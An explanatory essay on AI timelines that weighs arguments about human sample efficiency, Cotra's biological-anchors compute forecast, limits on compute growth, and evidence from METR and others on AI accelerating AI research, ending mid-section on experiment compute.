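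### Where people still learn better

A child who hears 15,000 words a day has heard about 100 million by the age of 18. Genewein and colleagues describe collections of training text with three trillion tokens, or roughly two trillion words, which is about 20,000 times as many as the child hears. People therefore have far better sample efficiency, meaning they need much less data to reach a given level of skill.

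The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machines. The same text teaches a model law, chemistry and dozens of languages, and no child learns all of that. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has prepared, while a model starts from random numbers. Once trained, a model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. But people still seem to be better at truly unfamiliar tasks. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives the example of a video game the player has never seen, which people master much faster than current AI systems do, though this is Patel's impression rather than a measurement.

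We know of no reason why machines must stay behind evolved brains. AIXI's prediction method makes the fewest possible mistakes on average over all computable worlds, so it sets a limit on sample efficiency. Nobody has shown that the human brain comes close to that limit.

Learning on the job is a related weakness. An employee who has spent six months at a company knows which client always pays late and which spreadsheet not to trust. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed between rounds of training, so anything it learns while working lasts only as long as it remains in the text the model can see or in notes it can consult later. Genewein and colleagues list this among the clear weaknesses of current systems, along with very long tasks and robust planning. Patel thinks such gaps explain why a system that "can solve Millennium Prize problems" still can't replace his video editor.

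The Remote Labor Index measures AI's progress on ordinary office work by testing systems on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Just over a year later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice as much as the next-best systems in its comparison.

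Professionals still do better on nearly six in ten of the index's projects. The index also leaves out some of what makes employees useful, such as remembering earlier work, since each project comes with its own instructions. But AI's score rose sixteenfold in a year, so it is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

Good measurements are harder to find for physical work. Driving is one of the physical jobs that engineers have tried hardest to automate, and a teenager can learn it with tens of hours of practice. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI until 2022, said in October 2025 that driverless cars still relied on remote human helpers more than people might expect. The cars have improved since then, but companies have generally introduced them one area at a time, whereas a person who has learned to drive in one city can usually cope in another straight away.

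### Is there a single scale to climb?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, attacked the idea of superintelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog, The Technium, in about 2017. His main objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity like loudness. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make squirrels smarter than us. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

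He is right about squirrels, but superintelligence doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. A system that is better than another at every task that matters is more capable, however many kinds of ability there are and however we weigh them.

Kelly's second argument is that engineering involves trade-offs, so no system can be best at everything. Two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, machines as a group beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at everything they do. His warning is sensible for any single program of limited size, but it matters less for a data centre, which can run thousands of specialised programs and give each task to the right one. Genewein and colleagues count such a collection as one system. Different abilities have also tended to improve together so far. Patel observes that GPT-6 does basically everything better than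 GPT-3, which would be surprising if every gain in one ability meant a loss in another.

Kelly also asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence isn't "us", or only a short distance above us. Chess and Go were already evidence in 2017, and a good deal of mathematics now is too. These examples don't prove that the limit is far above us in every field, and in some it may not be. An expert at noughts and crosses, for example, already plays perfectly, so a machine can't play it better.

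### Chaos, experiments and diminishing returns

Even a very large increase in intelligence might achieve less than people imagine. One reason is chaos. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow at a roughly constant rate, so a forecast stays useful for about:

time = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the measurements start out 100 times more accurate than the forecast needs to be. The forecast lasts for 6.6 doublings, or 13 days. Making every measurement 1,000 times more accurate adds only 20 days. The real atmosphere is harder to forecast because the smallest errors grow fastest. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that no improvement in measurement could push the forecast past a fixed limit. More intelligence can't recover information that nobody collected. Genewein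 and colleagues also list living things, economies and societies as hard to simulate precisely.

This seriously limits what a machine can predict, but limits what it can do much less. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its end will fall, but most people can keep it upright on their palm by watching it and correcting its movements. A system that reacts quickly can steer many things it can't predict. It might never know what an economy will do in three years, but it might still respond to this week's figures better than any government does.

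Kelly also objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the papers and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to do the experiments, which can't go faster than the cells grow.

The effect is easy to calculate. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

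1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a ten-year drug project consists of three years of thinking and seven of experiments and trials, thinking 1,000 times faster shortens it to about seven years, a speedup of only 1.4 times. Proving the Riemann hypothesis requires no experiments, so how quickly AI could prove it is a poor guide to how quickly AI could cure a disease.

But the calculation assumes that a better thinker would do the same experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If a superintelligence could choose candidates well enough that half succeeded, each new drug would need two attempts on average instead of ten. It could also plan many experiments at once and learn more from each. Kelly is right that experiments would still limit how fast biology advances, but it could advance several times faster than it does today. A later section covers how much the same delays slow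 AI research.

Finally, each improvement may require more compute than the last. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average error in predicting text fell in proportion to compute^−0.05. Halving the error therefore takes about a million times as much compute (2^20). If intelligence improves that slowly, even AI running in enormous data centres might be only moderately more intelligent than humans.

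Such a number is hard to translate into ability. People's next words are partly unpredictable, so no predictor can get the error down to zero, and a small reduction can reflect a large gain in understanding. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in compute could produce anything from steady to exponential growth in ability. The Remote Labor Index shows no sign of a slowdown yet, but one year's results aren't enough to tell which kind of growth to expect.

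The value of a small advantage also depends on the task. In a direct contest, a moderate lead can be decisive. Under chess's rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points. Matrix multiplication, by contrast, leaves limited room for improvement, because the best known exponent is about 2.37 and even a superintelligence could not get it below 2.

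## Turning the bound into a date

An estimate of how much compute human-level AI needs doesn't by itself tell anyone when it will arrive. To get a date, a forecaster also has to project how much compute the largest AI project will have each year, and find the year in which supply overtakes need. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the wait is:

years = log₁₀(FLOP needed ÷ FLOP of the largest training run so far) ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)

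Because of the logarithms, the growth rate often matters more than the estimate of how much compute is needed. If compute grows tenfold a year, overestimating the requirement a thousandfold makes the forecast only three years too late. If it grows 1.4-fold a year, roughly the pace of Moore's law, the same mistake makes the forecast about 20 years too late.

### The biological-anchors forecast

Cotra used this method in 2020 to forecast transformative AI. The evolution anchor was one of her six "biological anchors". She assumed the algorithms of 2020 for all six and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be about right.

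| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation a brain does while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and each example lasts years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
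| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Even the evolution anchor is too low | | 10% |

The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, while one that is learning to run a company might have to wait a year. For the three horizon anchors, the calculation is:

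training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × horizon in seconds × number of examples

Cotra assumed a network that uses 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. If it needs 10^14 examples, training takes 3 × 10^31 FLOP with a horizon (the length of experience per example) of 32 seconds, 3 × 10^34 with nine hours and 3 × 10^37 with a year, all within roughly a factor of three of her medians. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A long one might be necessary if AI has to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, because training would then consist of many attempts to master something difficult over months.

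Epoch AI summarises her supply-side assumptions. The price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Combining all this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

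Cotra has since moved her dates earlier. In 2022 she put the median at about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, mainly because AI might transform the world as soon as it could do most of the work of AI research. That seemed easier than doing nearly everything a remote worker can do. In January 2026 she published forecasts of AI's progress in software engineering that year, and by February she thought they were much too conservative.

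### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation one brain does in its first 32 years, which is about a billion seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, because AI systems learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. In a rough comparison of other technologies with their natural counterparts, the human-made versions also seemed to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as many resources to manufacture.

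That put the median at 10^27 FLOP. She then argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have noticed. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million, and plenty of companies could have paid a thousand times more for a system that would transform the economy. She therefore ruled out values below 10^23 and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, which raised the median to 10^28.

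The 10^24 FLOP covers a child's learning, but not the search that produced a brain able to learn so well, so it is an upper bound only for someone who already has a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes takes the anchor more seriously because he expects researchers to find such an algorithm. His reasoning is consistent, but it moves the uncertainty from the amount of compute to the date of a discovery, which nobody can predict from a growth curve.

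### The distance to 10^41

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Dividing 10^41 by this gives 2 × 10^14, a gap of 14.3 orders of magnitude.

How long the gap would take to close depends on what one expects to grow. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a tenfold increase in compute every 6.7 years, which reflects only the falling price of computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending 2.5-fold, so the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. Better algorithms contribute another factor of 3, so effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. The table starts from Grok 4's release in July 2025 and also includes the higher estimates for rerunning evolution, which allow for luck or more detailed neurons.

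| Compute needed | Gap in orders of magnitude | 6.7 years per factor of ten | 4 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 FLOP | 14.3 | 96 years (2121) | 24 years (2049) | 14 years (2039) |
| 10^47, with a correction for luck | 20.3 | 136 years (2161) | 34 years (2059) | 20 years (2045) |
| 10^52, with detailed neurons | 25.3 | 170 years (2195) | 42 years (2067) | 25 years (2050) |

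Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, with a range of 4 to 6. At that rate, it would reach 10^41 earlier, in about 2046.

The comparison understates the engineers' compute, because evolution's total includes every failed design while Grok 4's includes only the final run. AI companies also use a lot of compute on experiments, but counting it would close little of the gap. A hundred data centres like today's largest, all running at full speed for a year, would do about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, which is still nearly 11 orders of magnitude less than evolution's total.

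### Why effective compute may be the wrong measure

The earliest dates, in the last column, depend on algorithms improving threefold a year. Researchers measure that improvement by how much less compute it takes to train a neural network to a given score, usually in recognising images or predicting text. Much of the improvement comes from better network designs and better training by gradient descent, which don't reduce the compute needed to simulate a billion years of worm evolution. Engineers could make evolutionary search more efficient too, but nobody has shown that its efficiency improves at a steady rate.

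Forecasters also risk counting the same efficiency gains twice. Someone who expects a well-designed search to need 10 orders of magnitude less compute than evolution did can subtract those 10 from the estimate of compute required, but can't then use the same improvements to project faster growth in the supply of compute.

Effective compute does make sense if 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of the compute needed to train a neural network with 2020 algorithms, which is how Cotra used it. Algorithmic progress since 2020 then counts too. Threefold improvement each year for five years is a factor of about 240, which makes Grok 4's run equivalent to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The gap shrinks to 11.9 orders of magnitude, and the crossing moves to about 2037. But this forecast assumes that gradient descent will work at that scale, which we can't confirm from the history of evolution.

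### How long compute can keep growing

Training compute has room to grow in the near term. The largest known data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s. If the chips achieved 40% of that in practice, the data centre could do nearly 7 × 10^27 FLOP in nine months, 13 times Grok 4's total.

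The trend predicts a run several times larger than Grok 4 by September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4, but no run of that size was publicly known by then. Developers now publish less, so larger runs may exist. Developers may also have found better uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies were putting a lot of compute into testing training methods, and that Grok 4 wasn't much better than models trained on less data.

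Part of the past growth came from running the chips for longer. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worth it, because developers would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027, and any further growth will have to come from more or better chips.

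The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows faster growth during a surge in 2023. Leading developers have outpaced the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used around 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Training compute that grew 5 times a year would have grown about 3.6 times a year without longer training runs. If a developer with an eighth of the world's AI compute grew its compute 3.6 times a year while the world's total grew 2.5 times, it would need all of it within six years. After that, its compute could grow only as fast as the total, and at 2.5 times a year the full 14.3 orders of magnitude would take 36 years.

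Spending also has a limit. If the cost of a $1 billion project grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would exceed the world's annual output within about 13 years.

Energy is an even harder limit. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, the figure used earlier for today's data centres, 10^41 FLOP would take 10^29 joules, as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth in 25,000 years. Chips a thousand times more efficient, which is about the most that engineers expect from conventional designs, would still need all of Earth's sunlight for 25 years. The table's date of 2049 is therefore only arithmetic, since nobody on Earth will do 10^41 FLOP on conventional chips by then. If AI reaches human level by that date, it will be because engineers found a way that needs far less energy.

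### What went wrong with the 2052 median

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander thinks the main premises of Cotra's forecast have held up well, but that a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible. He relies largely on John Crox, who in 2025 compared the growth rates assumed by Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. They had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it had grown by a factor of 10.7.

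The forecasters were fairly close on spending and chip prices. Most of their error was in algorithms, whose efficiency they expected to grow about 30% a year but which actually about tripled each year. Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on general ability. Progress on the most advanced models was actually faster, perhaps because AlexNet's task was already fairly easy and left less room for improvement.

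Halving the compute needed every 2.5 years reduces it by a factor of 16 over ten years, while tripling efficiency every year reduces it by a factor of 59,000. Alexander describes the gap in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude. Shrinking it by a factor of 3.6 a year would close it in 22 years, and a factor of 10.7 would close it in 12. Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and got a date of 2030.

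Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. But her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, had pointed out one reason before the error was clear. The model used single values instead of ranges for some of the most important growth rates, which made its final probabilities look more certain than they were.

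### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw as much power as a brain, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, so counting the operations in a brain, or in all of evolution, reveals very little about what an AI will need. Moravec had made this mistake in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which used a comparison with the brain to project human-level AI for about 2010.

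Separately, Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were too late. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he expected researchers to find better ones first. He gave few dates of his own, though *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute, mentions a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

Defenders of the anchors replied that they don't have to predict how people will build AI. They only have to describe one compute-heavy method that would probably work, and any method that needs less compute would just make the date earlier. Yudkowsky answered that people who don't know how to build a mind could easily waste more compute than biology used, so the compute-heavy method might not work either. He is right that this prevents the anchors from being strict upper bounds, but forecasters can still use them by giving some probability to each anchor being too low, as Cotra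 did.

The comparison with energy is also imperfect because giving a neural network more training compute has made it more capable over many orders of magnitude, whereas giving a computer more watts doesn't make it more intelligent. Alexander argues that Cotra has been right on this point. Up to early 2026, progress had been mostly smooth and measurable in effective compute, without the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky was closer on the dates, though, and Alexander admits it is hard to tell whether the anchors worked or Cotra was lucky.

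The biological part of Cotra's forecast probably contributed little. Its estimates range from 10^24 FLOP for a brain's lifetime to 10^41 for its evolution, and nothing in biology shows where in that range an engineered system should fall. Cotra chose the weights mostly from what she knew about machine learning. Alexander also notes that the forecast hardly changes if one removes every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The forecast depended much more on her assumption that compute drives progress and on how fast she expected compute to grow.

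### After the lifetime anchor

Training runs passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP years ago. Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022, according to Epoch AI. It could explain some jokes and solve many school-level maths problems, but it couldn't have done most people's jobs. GPT-4 used about 20 times the lifetime figure a year later, and Grok 4 used 500 times. A few months after Grok 4's release, the best AI agent scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

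So 10^24 FLOP wasn't enough with the algorithms people had. Anyone who took it as a best guess would have expected human-level AI in about 2022. Multiplying it by 1,000 helped, but Grok 4's training run, adjusted for better algorithms, was equivalent to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is 12 times Cotra's final median for the lifetime anchor, so the low weight she gave the anchor, 5%, looks reasonable. Byrnes can reply that these systems don't use the brain's algorithm, so they don't test his version of the anchor.

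The evolution anchor misleads in the opposite direction. Cotra noticed in 2020 that AlphaStar's training used less computation than the world's nervous systems perform in a second. If AI training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar would have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Yet it could play StarCraft at a professional level. Someone who took 10^41 as a best guess would have had no reason to expect Grok 4 to write working software.

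Systems trained with far less than 10^41 FLOP can already do much of what people find difficult, though not yet everything people can do. Human-level AI therefore very likely needs much less than 10^41 FLOP, but we don't know how much less. Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor and her evolution anchor are 13 orders of magnitude apart, which is equivalent to 13 years of growth at tenfold a year or 33 years at 2.5-fold a year.

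## Whether AI research by AI brings superintelligence close

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so each improvement can help bring the next one sooner. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason some forecasters now expect superintelligence within a few years. Forecasters who only extrapolate past trends in compute and algorithms leave it out, because they assume that people will keep doing the research at about their usual pace. Recursive self-improvement hardly existed in evolution. Natural selection occasionally improved its own search, as when sexual reproduction appeared, but more intelligent apes didn't produce better mutations.

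### When the feedback loop speeds up

I. J. Good thought that a machine better than people at designing machines would certainly set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why it might not. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and this can cancel out the benefit of having better researchers. They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

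dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling it halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. L is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If L stays fixed and β is above zero, the percentage growth in A slows. Industries from farming to semiconductors have usually followed this pattern, needing more and more researchers to keep growing at a steady rate.

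Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, L grows in proportion to A. The right-hand side becomes A^(1+λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

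The table shows how long ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) would take for different values of r, assuming that the first doubling takes a year and that doubling the labour doubles the speed of research.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 19 days | 3.4 years |

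According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. All are above 1, but they come from limited data and a very simplified model. They also apply to a future in which AI does all the research, whereas people still do some of it today.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimated how strong the loop is today. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating, even with no growth in staff or compute, if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain had been about 9% per point. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% per point and 4-fold at 15%. They call their estimate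 a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The loop was too weak in September 2026 to keep progress accelerating on its own, but they say the gain had recently been rising, so that might soon change.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about AI research by AI comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It dated models from the day most employees could use them, since a model can speed up research long before its public release.

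Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Its models' scores on that index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow just before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger than it was.

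METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 about 80% of the speedup came from AI doing research. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR's independent judgement, made after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, is much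 better evidence than the company's own announcement. But it is one judgement about one company, and the evidence readers can check is compatible with almost no acceleration.

### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubled labour

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Anthropic has also reported that its engineers each produce eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

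A twelvefold gain in labour could nonetheless be consistent with progress that has only doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. The reasoning has three steps:

1. AI progress comes from training compute as well as from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
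2. Better algorithms come from experiments as well as from labour. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of 2.5 to 3. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's finding, Cotra puts this at 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After months of it, keeping up the same pace takes even more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

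Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate. The figure depends on the second step's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, and the strongest objection to short timelines concerns the same assumption.

### Longer tasks and unaided research

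METR also measures the length of tasks AI can complete. Its testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that doubling rate continues, the longest horizon would pass 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028.

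The doubling time seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with allowances for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because if the human times are all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3.

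It is also unclear how much progress each doubling of the time horizon represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are roughly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has enough data on year-long tasks to know whether they follow the same pattern as day-long ones.

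Research also includes work that nobody can check quickly. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that, of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

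These figures come from real work at a leading AI company, which makes them more relevant than most benchmarks. But staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the figures understate progress if staff give agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if staff learn to avoid tasks at which agents fail. A two-hour task is also a small part of a research project, so an agent that finishes half of such tasks can't necessarily do half of a researcher's job.

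### The forecasts for 2027

METR's assessment strongly influenced the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists once a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All of the group's forecasters now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

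The group used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
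| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but they aren't independent. All of these methods rely heavily on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so an error in either would shift several dates at once.

The full model has the extra problem that it has just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues take METR's finding to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 below 4%. Keeping only the runs that match the speedup therefore selects unusual versions of the model. The group looked for the cause of the failure and came to no firm conclusion. The failure is a good reason to expect AI sooner than the old model predicted, but it doesn't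 justify trusting a date as precise as February 2027.

The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Such a slowdown would be a defeater, in Chalmers's terms. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow its work on capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist made a similar appeal and called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

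### Patel's case for 2030

Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence more strictly, as AI that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts, so neither Patel's forecast nor the AI Futures Project's is directly about superintelligence in their sense. But the difference may be small in practice, because a company with one system as good as the best experts could run a great many copies of it.

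Patel's main argument is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already excels at. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model, which it can measure. A lot of progress also comes from combining existing ideas. His example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Researchers had identified its key ingredient, attention, well before 2017, and an AI researcher Patel knows thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI system that can draw on every paper and keep trying combinations should be good at finding ones that work.

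Cindy Wu objects that someone has to choose what to measure, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal such as "general intelligence" into a score that a system can't cheat on. Patel replies that good scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also helped run a study of training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better artificially generated text. Both are ordinary work for AI researchers and don't require experts in other fields.

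Patel's reply is convincing for the early part of training, where predicting text is a clear goal. Wu's objection is stronger for everything else, because METR's models failed at designing good tests. People could keep writing the tests while AI does the rest, but then they would limit the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do. In a model like this, AI has to become capable of more of those tasks, not just cheaper to run.

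### Longer forecasts

Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He has argued that each major new AI ability has required a large increase in compute, that AI still lacks several important abilities, and that clever software can't replace the compute and real-world data needed to develop them.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, argued in 2025 that the timing of human-level AI depends on whether the present surge of investment is enough to produce it. Spending on AI can't keep growing at its current rate beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes enormously profitable. If it doesn't, compute will grow much more slowly, and repeating this decade's increase would take until about 2050. On this view, human-level AI could arrive fairly soon or take decades, but is less likely to arrive in between. The economist John Quiggin expects a longer wait.

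Full automation is harder to achieve than a superhuman AI researcher, because it includes physical work and every job that companies are slow to change. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2040 therefore exists because people are forecasting different things. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about whether AI can speed up its own development without a matching increase in compute.

### Compute for experiments

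Someone with an idea for a better training method has to test it, and the test needs chips. If AI makes researchers ten times faster at having ideas and writing code but the number of chips stays the same, the ideas may just have to wait in a longer queue. Economists often model this with a formula such as:

research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

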